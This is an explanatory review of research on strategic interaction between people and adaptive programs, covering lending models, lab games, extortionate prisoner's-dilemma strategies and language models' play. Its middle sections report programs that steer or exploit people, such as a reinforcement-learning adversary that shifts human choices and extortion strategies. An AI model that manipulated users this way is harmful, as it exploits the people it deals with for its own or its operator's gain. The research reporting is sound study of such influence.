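A more recent model casts doubt on whether fast retraining is good for the system. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) considers many lenders and users, none of whom plans ahead. Creditworthy users can leave their applications unchanged or pay 5 to strengthen them. Other users will repay only if they improve, which costs 5, but they can fake improvement for 1. A loan is worth 50 to any user. In the basic version, a lender gains 10 from a loan if the user repays it and loses 50 otherwise.

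Lenders can be lenient, medium or strict. A lenient lender accepts every applicant and never does better than a medium one, so the analysis covers only medium and strict lenders.

| | Creditworthy, unchanged | Creditworthy, strengthened | Faked | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium lender** | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| **Strict lender** | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |

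Successful strategies spread. If x is the share of lenders with a given policy, f is that policy's average payoff and f̄ is the average over all lenders, then x changes at the rate

r · x(f − f̄).

Users follow the same equation without r, so r measures how fast lenders adapt compared with users.

When half the users are creditworthy, every starting point tested leads to the same result. All lenders become strict, creditworthy users strengthen their applications, and the others fake and get rejected. (The model doesn't let users leave their applications alone. Those who fake would be better off with that option, but adding it would not change the outcome for anyone else.) Lenders make no mistakes, but nobody improves, and creditworthy users bear an unnecessary burden.

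Medium lenders can survive widespread faking only if creditworthy users make up more than 50/(50 + 10), or about 83 per cent, of the population. Above that share, profit from good loans exceeds the losses to fakers.

The outcome changes if medium lenders can recognise every faker. Then 96 per cent of starting points lead to a mix of medium lenders, creditworthy users who pay nothing extra, and other users who improve. Couto and colleagues accept that catching every faker is unrealistic.

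In one version of the model, strict lenders also tell rejected applicants what they would have to change. The lenders accept those who really improve and still detect fakers. From most starting points, all the uncreditworthy users improve, but creditworthy users still spend resources strengthening their applications.

If medium lenders and improving users are common at the start, the populations can cycle instead of settling. Faking spreads because medium lenders accept it, and their losses make strict lenders more successful. Users then go back to improving, but strict lenders lose business from creditworthy users who leave their applications unchanged, so medium lenders recover and faking returns. With the basic payoffs, the cycles centre on a point where 92 per cent of lenders are medium and 20 per cent of uncreditworthy users fake. Creditworthy users do better here than in the steady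 outcome because they pay nothing extra.

Faster retraining can leave lenders worse off. Couto and colleagues test this in a model where 85 per cent of users are creditworthy and lenders gain 20 from each good loan. When lenders adapt at the same speed as users, 30 per cent of starting points lead to lenders of medium strictness who accept fakers. That share rises to 52 per cent when lenders adapt five times as fast. These lenders earn 9.5 per applicant, compared with 17 when all lenders are strict.

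The equations suggest why. Suppose most creditworthy users start with unchanged applications, so medium lenders earn more. If lenders adapt quickly, strict ones may almost disappear before these users respond. Once fewer than 10 per cent of lenders are strict, strengthening an application is no longer worthwhile. If lenders adapt slowly, creditworthy users have time to strengthen their applications, and strict lenders can then win their business while turning fakers away.

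### Why the two models disagree about speed

Couto and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from that of Zrnic and colleagues because they model many decision-makers instead of one. That alone can't explain the difference, because their equation for lenders also describes a single lender that chooses between the two policies by exponential weights, the algorithm from the last section, in very small steps. Competition might matter more if users could choose their lender. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) finds that retraining only on current users, which can work well for a single decision-maker, works poorly for competing services.

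In the 85 per cent case, a lender that could lead would commit to being strict, because creditworthy users would then strengthen their applications. If users could lead, creditworthy users would leave their applications unchanged and the others would fake. The lender's best response would still be the medium policy, which earns 9.5, compared with nothing for the strict policy. Fast retraining therefore makes the users' preferred outcome more likely, much as Zrnic and colleagues would predict. Whether the system also benefits depends on the model. In the logistic-regression model, people with positive labels never change their features, so a system can't gain by making them prove themselves. In the lending model it can, but a lender loses that advantage if it retrains quickly.

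The models also differ in how far users look ahead. In the linear example, users who lead hold back because they expect the system to react. In Couto and colleagues' model, users copy whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff, and faking always costs 4 less than improving. When half the users are creditworthy, this hurts all users. If just under a third of the uncreditworthy users faked and the rest improved, medium lenders would earn more than strict ones even if creditworthy users paid nothing extra, and every user would get at least 45. Instead, creditworthy users end up with 45 and the others with −1, because no individual has a reason to improve.

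## Can an adaptive system steer the person it plays with?

The models of spam filters and lenders make assumptions about how people respond to a system, but researchers have also tested this in laboratory games where people play against programs built to bring about a particular outcome. A program can move people towards that outcome without knowing their preferences, even when they respond sensibly to everything they see. But people resist much more when the result is unfair to them and they may be playing against another person.

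### Moving a pointer against a hidden machine

Chasnov and colleagues ran three online experiments, each with 20 new participants. A participant moved a pointer left or right and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The pointer's position set a number h, from −1 to 1. The height of the bar depended on h and on a second number, m, which a machine chose out of sight. The participant's cost, shown by the bar, was

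½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

and the machine's cost was ½m² − hm + h², as in the first section. The participant would do best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine at h = 0 and m = 0. Neither side controls both numbers, so the outcome depends on how each adapts. The table shows four possible outcomes, with costs worked out from the two formulas.

| Outcome | h | m | Participant's cost | Machine's cost |
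|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, participant leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine kept moving m towards the current h, the value that minimised its own cost. The researchers tested seven speeds in random order. At the slowest, m stayed at −0.2, and the participant's best position was also −0.2. At the fastest, the machine copied the pointer immediately, so the participant's movements changed both numbers together. When m equals h, the participant's cost is 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

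Participants behaved much as this predicts. At the slowest speed, their positions differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest speed it was the other way round. Participants therefore led when the machine was fast. They must have noticed, at least implicitly, what happened after the machine reacted. If they had kept moving in whatever direction lowered their cost for the current m, the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled.

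What people can see also affects whether they lead. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect of speed when the participant, the machine or both chose two numbers instead of one, with 30 participants in each version. Another 30 people also saw a grid of shaded dots showing what their cost would be at nearby pointer positions. This moved play back towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for the participant, probably because the dots showed costs with the machine's current action held fixed. They guided participants to the best position at that moment without showing how the machine would react.

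### Modelling the participant and experimenting on them

In the second experiment, the machine tried to predict how participants would react. It followed the rule m = Lh and began by copying the pointer, with L = 1. It then ran trials in pairs, adding a small constant to m in one trial of each pair, and measured how much h changed per unit change in m. In theory, h falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in m. For a participant who always reacted that way, the machine's best rule would be L = 1.17.

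But participants' reactions depend on the rule. Under a steeper rule, each movement of the pointer changes m more, and participants benefit from a larger m, so they do best to move further right. If the machine keeps measuring and revising, L approaches 1.35, and the game reaches the third outcome in the table. The participant's cost is then a quarter lower than at the start, while the machine's has more than doubled. Over ten rounds, the machine's rule moved significantly in this direction, but participants' positions did not shift significantly, so the experiment only weakly supports the predicted gain for participants.

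The machine in the third experiment had no model of the participant. It followed the same kind of rule and again ran trials in pairs, this time with slightly different values of L. After each pair, it moved L toward the value that had given it the lower cost. Lowering L from 1 to 0.7 moves the participant's best position from h = 0.2 to about 0.09 and reduces the machine's cost from 0.02 to about 0.005. The machine therefore keeps lowering L until it reaches 5/11, where the participant's best position is exactly 0.

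At that point the participant has no reason to move. Moving right by a tiny distance d raises their cost by (2/15)d directly. It also raises m by (5/11)d, which lowers their cost by (22/75) × (5/11)d = (2/15)d. The two effects cancel, so both numbers stay where the machine's cost is lowest. The machine doesn't need information about the participant's costs, because participants' choices already reflect them. Similarly, a shop can try two loyalty schemes and keep the more profitable one without working out what its customers want.

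After ten rounds, participants had moved significantly away from the Stackelberg equilibrium and towards the machine's optimum. The machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum, but with only 20 participants this doesn't prove that the machine had fully reached its goal, and L still differed significantly from 5/11. Play also moved to the machine's optimum when the researchers started from L = 0, changed the shape of the cost functions, or placed the optimum at nine different points. Those nine points lay within 0.1 of zero in each direction, so they are modest evidence that such a machine could steer people to any outcome it was set to reach.

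Participants did worse at the machine's optimum than when they led a machine that copied them, with a predicted cost of 0.096 rather than 0.080, but they still did better than in the Nash equilibrium. Whether the machine harmed them therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Participants in the third experiment were naive users in the sense of the second section. They responded well to the rule in each trial but apparently did not consider that their responses would determine the next rule. Someone who understood the procedure could put up with a taller bar for a few trials to make a rule they disliked appear to work badly for the machine. Chasnov and colleagues accept that people could reason at this higher level, and add that the machine could then go one level higher. Their participants had little reason to try this, because they could not see the machine's actions, each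 trial lasted 20 seconds, and they received 2 dollars regardless of the bar's height.

A machine can also use people's reactions to help them. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the participant chooses h and the machine chooses m. Both have the same cost, ½h² + ½m², but only the participant can see it. Suppose the machine first guesses that the cost is lowest at h = 0.4 and m = 0.5. It holds m at 0.5, and the participant moves to h = 0, which becomes the new guess for h. The machine then sets m = 0.5 + (h − 0.4), so that the participant's movements also change m. The participant now does best at h = −0.05, which makes m = 0.05, the new guess for m. Each later round halves the remaining error.

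In tests with 140 people, the machine's guesses consistently approached the true minimum within ten rounds. The researchers say a key limitation is that they chose the participants' goal themselves. They hope to use the method in devices such as powered leg supports, where the goal might be to walk with as little energy as possible.

Other systems estimate a person's costs. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* tested one on ten people in a tracking task. The system's estimate of the weight participants put on position levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and fell rapidly when they became passive. Such a system can detect that someone has stopped trying, whereas Chasnov and colleagues' third machine tracks only its own cost.

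### How extortion works

A program can also steer people by making its cooperation depend on theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma used in these studies, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that when the game is repeated, one player can impose a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant, and they need only four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round.

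Some of them are extortionate, meaning that they make full cooperation most profitable for the other player while keeping the larger share of the gains. The table describes one that researchers have tested on people. The change in the program's cooperation is its probability of cooperating next, minus 1 if it has just cooperated or minus 0 if it has just defected. Gains are the amounts by which payoffs exceed 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

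| Last round | Probability that the program cooperates next | Change in its cooperation, times 13 | Program's gain | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | −13 | −1 | 4 |
| Only the user cooperated | 7/13 | 7 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the number in the third column equals the program's gain minus three times the user's gain. The program's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever, so over a long game the changes must average zero. The program's average gain is therefore three times the user's:

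program's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (user's average payoff − 1).

The user can't change this relation but can change how much both sides get. If the user always defects, the program soon does too, and each gets 1 per round. If the user tosses a coin in every round, the user averages 1.52 and the program 2.56. If the user always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the user averages 1.91 and the program 3.73. The user does best by always cooperating, although the program takes three quarters of the gains over mutual defection.

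A generous strategy of the same type uses 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, as its baseline payoff instead of 1. The version tested on people always cooperates if the user cooperated in the previous round. It cooperates with probability 2/11 if only the user defected, and 4/11 if both did. If average payoffs fall below 3, the program's falls three times as far below 3 as the user's. If the user always cooperates, both get 3, and if the user always defects, the user gets 2.23 and the program 0.69.

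A user who always defects against the generous program therefore earns more than one who always cooperates with the extortionate program. But cooperating earns more than defecting against either program, by 0.77 against the generous one and 0.91 against the extortionate one. A user who cared only about money would cooperate fully with either, and the extortionate program would earn more than the generous one.

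### Why people resisted extortion in one experiment and accepted it in another

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Germany played 60 rounds against strong or mild versions of these strategies. The strong versions were the two just described. The students came to the laboratory in groups of six, and the instructions did not mention the number of rounds or whether the opponent was a person or a computer.

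The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, as the theory predicts. But students cooperated with them in only 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent with the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 playing generous programs.

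Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' lack of cooperation as costly punishment. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortionate program lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. They note that this ratio of about 2.6 to 1 is typical of experiments in which people pay to punish others. But the program's rule fixes the ratio at about 3 to 1, so the ratio is not evidence of what the students intended.

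A simpler habit, tending to copy the other side's last move, could explain much of the result. Students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the other side had cooperated and 22.0 per cent of the time after it had defected. Over a long game, someone who followed only those two percentages would cooperate about 37 per cent of the time with the extortionate programs and 63 per cent with the generous ones. This difference is about three quarters of the observed gap. The calculation is rough because the two percentages are averages over different students and programs. Fairness probably mattered too, since more than half of the students said equality had affected their decisions.

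A later experiment produced the opposite result in one condition. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the two strong strategies on 256 students. They varied whether participants knew they were playing against a computer and whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds.

| Condition | Which program earned more |
|---|---|
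| Not told about the computer, 60 rounds | Generous |
| Not told about the computer, 500 rounds | Generous, by a larger margin |
| Told about the computer, 60 rounds | No significant difference |
| Told about the computer, 500 rounds | Extortionate, by 30 per cent |

In the last condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Participants cooperated with them at similar rates, 68.4 and 64.5 per cent respectively. The generous program earned less because it takes most of the loss whenever cooperation fails. By the relations above, participants averaged about 1.65 against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one.

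People cooperated with the generous program about as often as in the German experiment, but they cooperated with the extortionate one twice as often. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

The two experiments are compatible because extortion works only if people find out that cooperating earns them more. After both sides defect, the extortionate program never cooperates until the other player has, so someone who answers each defection with another never learns that continuing to cooperate would bring higher payoffs. Wang and colleagues found that participants who knew they were facing a computer were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. They suggest that people demand less fairness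 from a machine. A longer game then gave these participants time to learn how likely the program was to cooperate after each outcome. When participants did not know they were facing a computer, extra rounds did not help the program, presumably because participants kept retaliating.

This explanation fits all four conditions, although the experiment did not test the participants' reasons directly. If it is right, telling users they are dealing with a program can make them easier to exploit, because they stop treating its behaviour as an insult and look for the most profitable reply.

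McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, also found that people don't learn purely from their own payoffs when payoff and fairness conflict. Their simulations show how a program could steer a selfish partner towards a fair result. In one game, cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. When both players changed strategy only to raise their own payoff, about 6 per cent of runs ended in mutual cooperation. When one player instead tried to raise the total payoff if the two were doing about equally well, and to reduce the difference if they were not, most runs ended in cooperation. Like an extortionate program, this player made cooperation its partner's best response, but it did not keep a larger share. The partners were simulated learners, so whether people would respond the same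 way remains to be tested.

### An adversary trained on a model of human choices

Extortionate strategies are derived mathematically, but a program can also learn to influence people by training on records of their choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network on people's past choices in a task until it could predict the next choice. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce a second program, the "adversary", that steered the first. Because the first network simulated a person, the adversary could train on it as often as necessary before being used with real people.

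In the main example, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and a smiling or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices, so that it couldn't reward the target every time.

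The adversary got around this limit through timing. It tended to put a reward on the target when the participant was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the participant was unlikely to choose that one. Suppose someone has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the target whenever the adversary assigns a reward to either square. They will collect about 20 of the 25 rewards on the target but only 5 of the 25 on the other square, so the target will seem four times as good even though both squares have the same number of rewards.

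Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated person chose it 76.4 per cent of the time, so the adversary kept most of its influence with real people. The researchers suggest that the two groups of people may have differed.

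The same method worked in two other tasks, a test of whether people could hold back a response and a game of social exchange. In the exchange game, the researchers also trained a version of the program to produce a fair outcome instead of an unfair one. Whoever defines the reward therefore decides whether the program exploits people or helps them.

### From small games to real services

These experiments are much simpler than most real services. In a news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that led the adversary study, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but considered its implications potentially "staggering" (*AIs influence on human decision making*, 2021).

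The researchers gave people a single clear goal, such as keeping a bar small or getting a high score, while real users have several goals and may change their minds. A system might still be able to steer them. Chasnov and colleagues' third machine needed only a measure of its own success, and a video service already has one in viewing time. The service could test two recommendation rules on similar groups of users and keep the one that people watch for longer. But in the laboratory, the result of each change was available within seconds, and nothing else changed in the meantime. The effect of a new recommendation rule may take weeks to appear, while users' tastes and the available videos also change.

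The adversary had a different advantage, because its model came from people doing exactly the same task. A platform with years of records may have suitable data for routine choices, but much less for new or rare ones. Its users may also behave differently once they realise it is trying to influence them. The 70 per cent result comes from people with no stated warning and no other source of information about the two squares.

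Real users can often leave, which matters most for extortion. Suppose a competing service offers a user 2 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. The strong extortionate program gives even a fully cooperative user only 1.91, so this user would switch. The mild version that Hilbe and colleagues tested gives the same user 2.54, so the user would stay, even though the program earns 3.31. Competition can limit how much a program extorts, but the program can still keep the larger share if it gives users more than the alternative does.

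## How do people and language models treat each other as opponents?

In the extortion experiments, people behaved differently when they knew their opponent was a computer. Other researchers have studied this difference by having people play the same game against a person and against a machine. Recently, they have also recorded how language models play when told their opponents are human.

### Expecting cooperation without returning it

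People expect an AI agent to be about as cooperative as a person, but they cooperate with it less. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Algorithm exploitation* from nine experiments that used four classic games and a new one about reciprocity.

The Trust game shows the pattern most clearly. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 and leaving the first player nothing. The second player already knows that the first has taken the risk, so a selfish choice can't be a precaution against being cheated.

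*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from the earlier US research. Everyone played one game once, for money, against either a person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated with the same probability as people in the same role, and participants read that its developers wanted it to care about outcomes much as people do. The table shows how many participants cooperated.

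| | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, first player** | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| **Trust game, second player** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American second players returned a person's trust more than twice as often as an AI's, although 83 per cent had predicted that the AI would trust them. Trusting earns the first player 70 points if the second player reciprocates and nothing otherwise, so it beats the safe 30 points on average only if at least 43 per cent reciprocate. An AI that always trusted would average 39 points against the Japanese participants but 24 against the Americans, so trusting the Americans is a bad strategy for maximising its points.

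The 2021 research also found that people cooperated less with AI only when this served their own interests, so they were not simply careless about how they treated a machine. Those who exploited an AI felt little guilt. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, and Japanese participants rated theirs at 2.5.

The abstract of the 2025 paper calls the effect "absent in Japan", which is a slightly stronger claim than the data support. Japanese second players cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with a person. This difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect. There is much better evidence, mainly from the Trust game, that the effect is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

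The reason the countries differ is less clear. The researchers mention Japan's animist and Buddhist traditions, in which objects may have souls. But they also cite a survey of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in Western countries. The experiment measured country of residence and did not test either explanation.

LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* gives an example from Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 paper. If drivers never let autonomous cars join the traffic, the cars will queue at the side of the road and make everybody's journey harder. A carmaker could respond by making its cars more assertive, which would protect their passengers but reduce the courtesy that made the cars safe to merge with.

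### Free-riding on a machine that does its share

Taking advantage of a cooperative machine doesn't always harm anyone. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) modelled groups that avoid a disaster only if enough members contribute. In an invented example, each of six members has 10 points and can contribute 2. Unless at least three contribute, everyone loses everything with probability 0.9. If three machines in the group always contribute, a person ends up with 8 points by contributing and 10 by not contributing. If only two machines contribute and no other person does, the person still ends up with 8 by contributing, but with an average of 1 by not contributing.

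In simulations by Terrucha and colleagues, players copied successful strategies. When the risk of disaster was high, they contributed much less alongside cooperative machines and more alongside unreliable ones. When the risk was low, machines made groups more successful without reducing the players' own contributions. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment with real people. Groups of three people and three AI agents avoided disaster no more often than groups of six people, but the people in the mixed groups kept more money on average.

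### Fifty years of computer opponents

Economists were using computer players in experiments long before language models existed. March (2019) reviewed 90 of these experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally against computers than against other people.

Some of this selfishness is reasonable. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefits the group. When computers replace the other members, people contribute about half as much. In these experiments, the computers' contributions were usually fixed in advance and their earnings usually went to nobody, so contributing could neither encourage the other players nor help them. Economists therefore attribute what people still contribute to confusion about the rules.

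March also found that people often learn to exploit computer players, including ones that learn, even when they start with little information about the program. In the theory of no-regret learners, an exploiter without such information may need a very long time to succeed. Participants in the zero-sum games March reviewed usually had 100 rounds or more to find a weakness, and the games had only a few actions.

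In one experiment that simulated competing firms, people outperformed several simple learning programs, including one that plays as if its opponent will keep to its average past behaviour, but they could not beat a program that simply imitated. In markets where buyers and sellers continuously post offers, sophisticated trading programs earned more than people did.

### When the machine acts for another person

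In many of these games, people could exploit the machine without reducing any person's payoff. In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in pairs, and ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of one member of the pair. That member still received the payoff, so the other player could not excuse exploiting ChatGPT on the grounds that it harmed no one.

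In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both choose a joint project, but a player who chooses it alone does badly. In the Coordination Game, the players only have to pick the same option. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.

| Participant's decision | Other side's decision made by a person | Made by ChatGPT |
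|---|---|---|
| Trusts the other side in a Trust Game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Chooses the joint project in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common option in the Coordination Game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the Ultimatum Game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The differences are modest but all in the same direction. Letting people personalise ChatGPT's decisions with seven questions about their character did not help.

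Selfishness can't explain the result of the Coordination Game, because neither player gains by failing to match. People were probably less sure what ChatGPT would pick than what another person would. They also rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, whereas participants in the study by Karpus and colleagues expected about the same from both, possibly because they had read a reassuring description of their AI agent, while most people already had an opinion of ChatGPT. The lower rate of trust in the table may therefore reflect caution as well as a willingness to exploit.

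The drop disappeared when people did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues summarise all five games in an index of how much a participant's decisions contribute to payoffs. The index was 0.69 towards a person, 0.65 towards ChatGPT when it took over at random, and 0.71 when participants didn't know which they faced. In this last condition, people delegated 41 per cent of their decisions to ChatGPT, and participants expected a good deal of delegation. The index would have been about 0.67 if they had acted as though there was a 41 per cent chance of facing ChatGPT, so they apparently treated the unknown partner much as they would a person.

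The design may have contributed to this. Participants made only one decision when the use of ChatGPT was hidden, but when it was open they made two side by side, one for each kind of partner, which could have led them to treat the two differently. Still, the result gives people a reason to conceal that a model is acting for them, and participants delegated slightly more often when nobody could tell, 41 per cent of the time against 38. Concealment is also fairly easy, since a separate group of 647 people could distinguish ChatGPT's decisions from human ones only when they also saw written justifications.

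### Talking before playing

The participants in that experiment could not negotiate, even though language models are built for conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. Each player received 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 37 and the other received nothing.

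Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 per cent. Another group, who chatted with a person before every round, cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model. This gap was no longer statistically significant by the last three games.

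Anwar and Georgalos conclude that once people can talk, there is no "machine penalty", some psychologists' term for lower cooperation with machines than with people. The experiment supports this, but it can't show whether there was a penalty before the talking started, because no group played another person in silence.

Self-interest alone could produce much of this cooperation. GPT-5.2 played roughly like tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Against that strategy, always cooperating earns an average of 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points. Always defecting earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an average total of 105. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 37, then 0, then 30 per round, for an average total of 133. A player who cared only about points would therefore cooperate throughout. The same is true against a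 person who plays tit-for-tat, but people are harder to predict.

This may be why people used different strategies against the two. When they could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, at an estimated 40 per cent, and unconditional cooperation made up 15 per cent. Against the model, unconditional cooperation made up 40 per cent and no one was estimated to play tit-for-tat. These estimates are rough because, when both players always cooperate, their choices don't show whether either would have retaliated. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. When cooperation with the model broke down, the person had nearly always defected first, and the model then punished for longer than people do.

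### What people expect from a language model

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used a guessing game to find out how clever people think language models are. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be around 50, so a player should guess well below that. If the others reason the same way, the player should go lower still. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but people rarely do, because they doubt that the others will.

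In April 2024, 72 students played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, an early model from Anthropic. They guessed 29 on average against students and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 was 4 per cent against students and 15 per cent (11 people) against the models. Six of those 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate with each other.

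All the students played against people first, so some may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In the three sessions where they had practised on other versions, the average fell by only 4.1 points, which is not statistically significant, though the rise in zeros was about as large as before. The study is better evidence that a minority of people think language models use equilibrium reasoning than that people in general do.

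The students overestimated the models. Both models chose 50, and ChatGPT confused the game with a different one. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any lower guess wins when two opponents choose the same number. A student who chose 0 faced a target of 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, and guesses of 23 or 40 would also have won. With this payoff rule, people could play against such models for a long time without discovering that they had misjudged them.

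### From GPT-4 to better pattern-finders

Early language models had clear weaknesses as opponents. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4 and other models that are now several generations old. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary of the results, GPT-4 tended not to forgive a single defection and did not respond to changes in the chance that the game would continue. A player who never forgives turns one slip into permanent conflict, and one who ignores how long the game will last can't tell when cooperation is worth protecting. The models did well in games that reward self-interest but badly in games that require coordination, such as one where two players want to meet but prefer different places.

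By 2026, researchers were finding models that exploited simple opponents better than people did. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models at rock-paper-scissors. Random play wins a third of the rounds whatever the opponent does, so a player can do better only by finding a pattern. The opponents were 15 programs of varying complexity. Some followed a rule based on recent moves 90 per cent of the time, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves. The researchers used existing records of 411 people, who had each played 300 rounds, and had four language models play under similar conditions.

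Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the rule-following programs more often than people did. This was mainly because they learned faster, and people who kept playing eventually reached similar win rates. No person or model beat the most complex of these programs, and all players did worse against the programs that adapted. The open model GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't use a long record of moves. The paper also describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

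To explain the difference, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs. It searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program that best described people simply counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also recorded which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed table.

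Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation. A count of its moves shows a third of each, which doesn't help predict the next one. A table of which move follows which shows after a few rounds that paper always follows rock, so the player should choose scissors after the opponent plays rock. The program for people could still learn to beat this opponent, because it also tracked which of its own moves had worked after each combination of previous moves, but this would take longer.

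These programs fit the data, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that people or models think this way. The game also rewards keeping tallies, which computers do well. Even so, a model that identifies a user's habits after a few exchanges could have an advantage in bargaining, where people rarely randomise.

### How models play when told who the opponent is

Models' choices in the guessing game also reflect assumptions about people. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played 50 times against each of three types of opponent, which existed only as descriptions in the prompt: "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you".

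Of the 28 models, 21 guessed lower against AI models than against people. The typical guess in this group was 20 against people and 0 against AI. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually guessed 0 against AI opponents. Others, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lowered their guesses less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 whoever the opponent was, as ChatGPT 3.5 had done with the students.

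A guess of 20 is sensible against people because it is the right answer if they average 30, and the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29 against one another. The models may have learned this from published experiments, which are common in textbooks, rather than working it out.

Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness and says that the models rank themselves above other AI models, and other AI models above people. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI models is weak. Among the 21 models, the difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" averaged about one point out of 100, and the typical model showed no difference. Adjusting to an opponent also requires only a belief about that opponent, not a concept of oneself.

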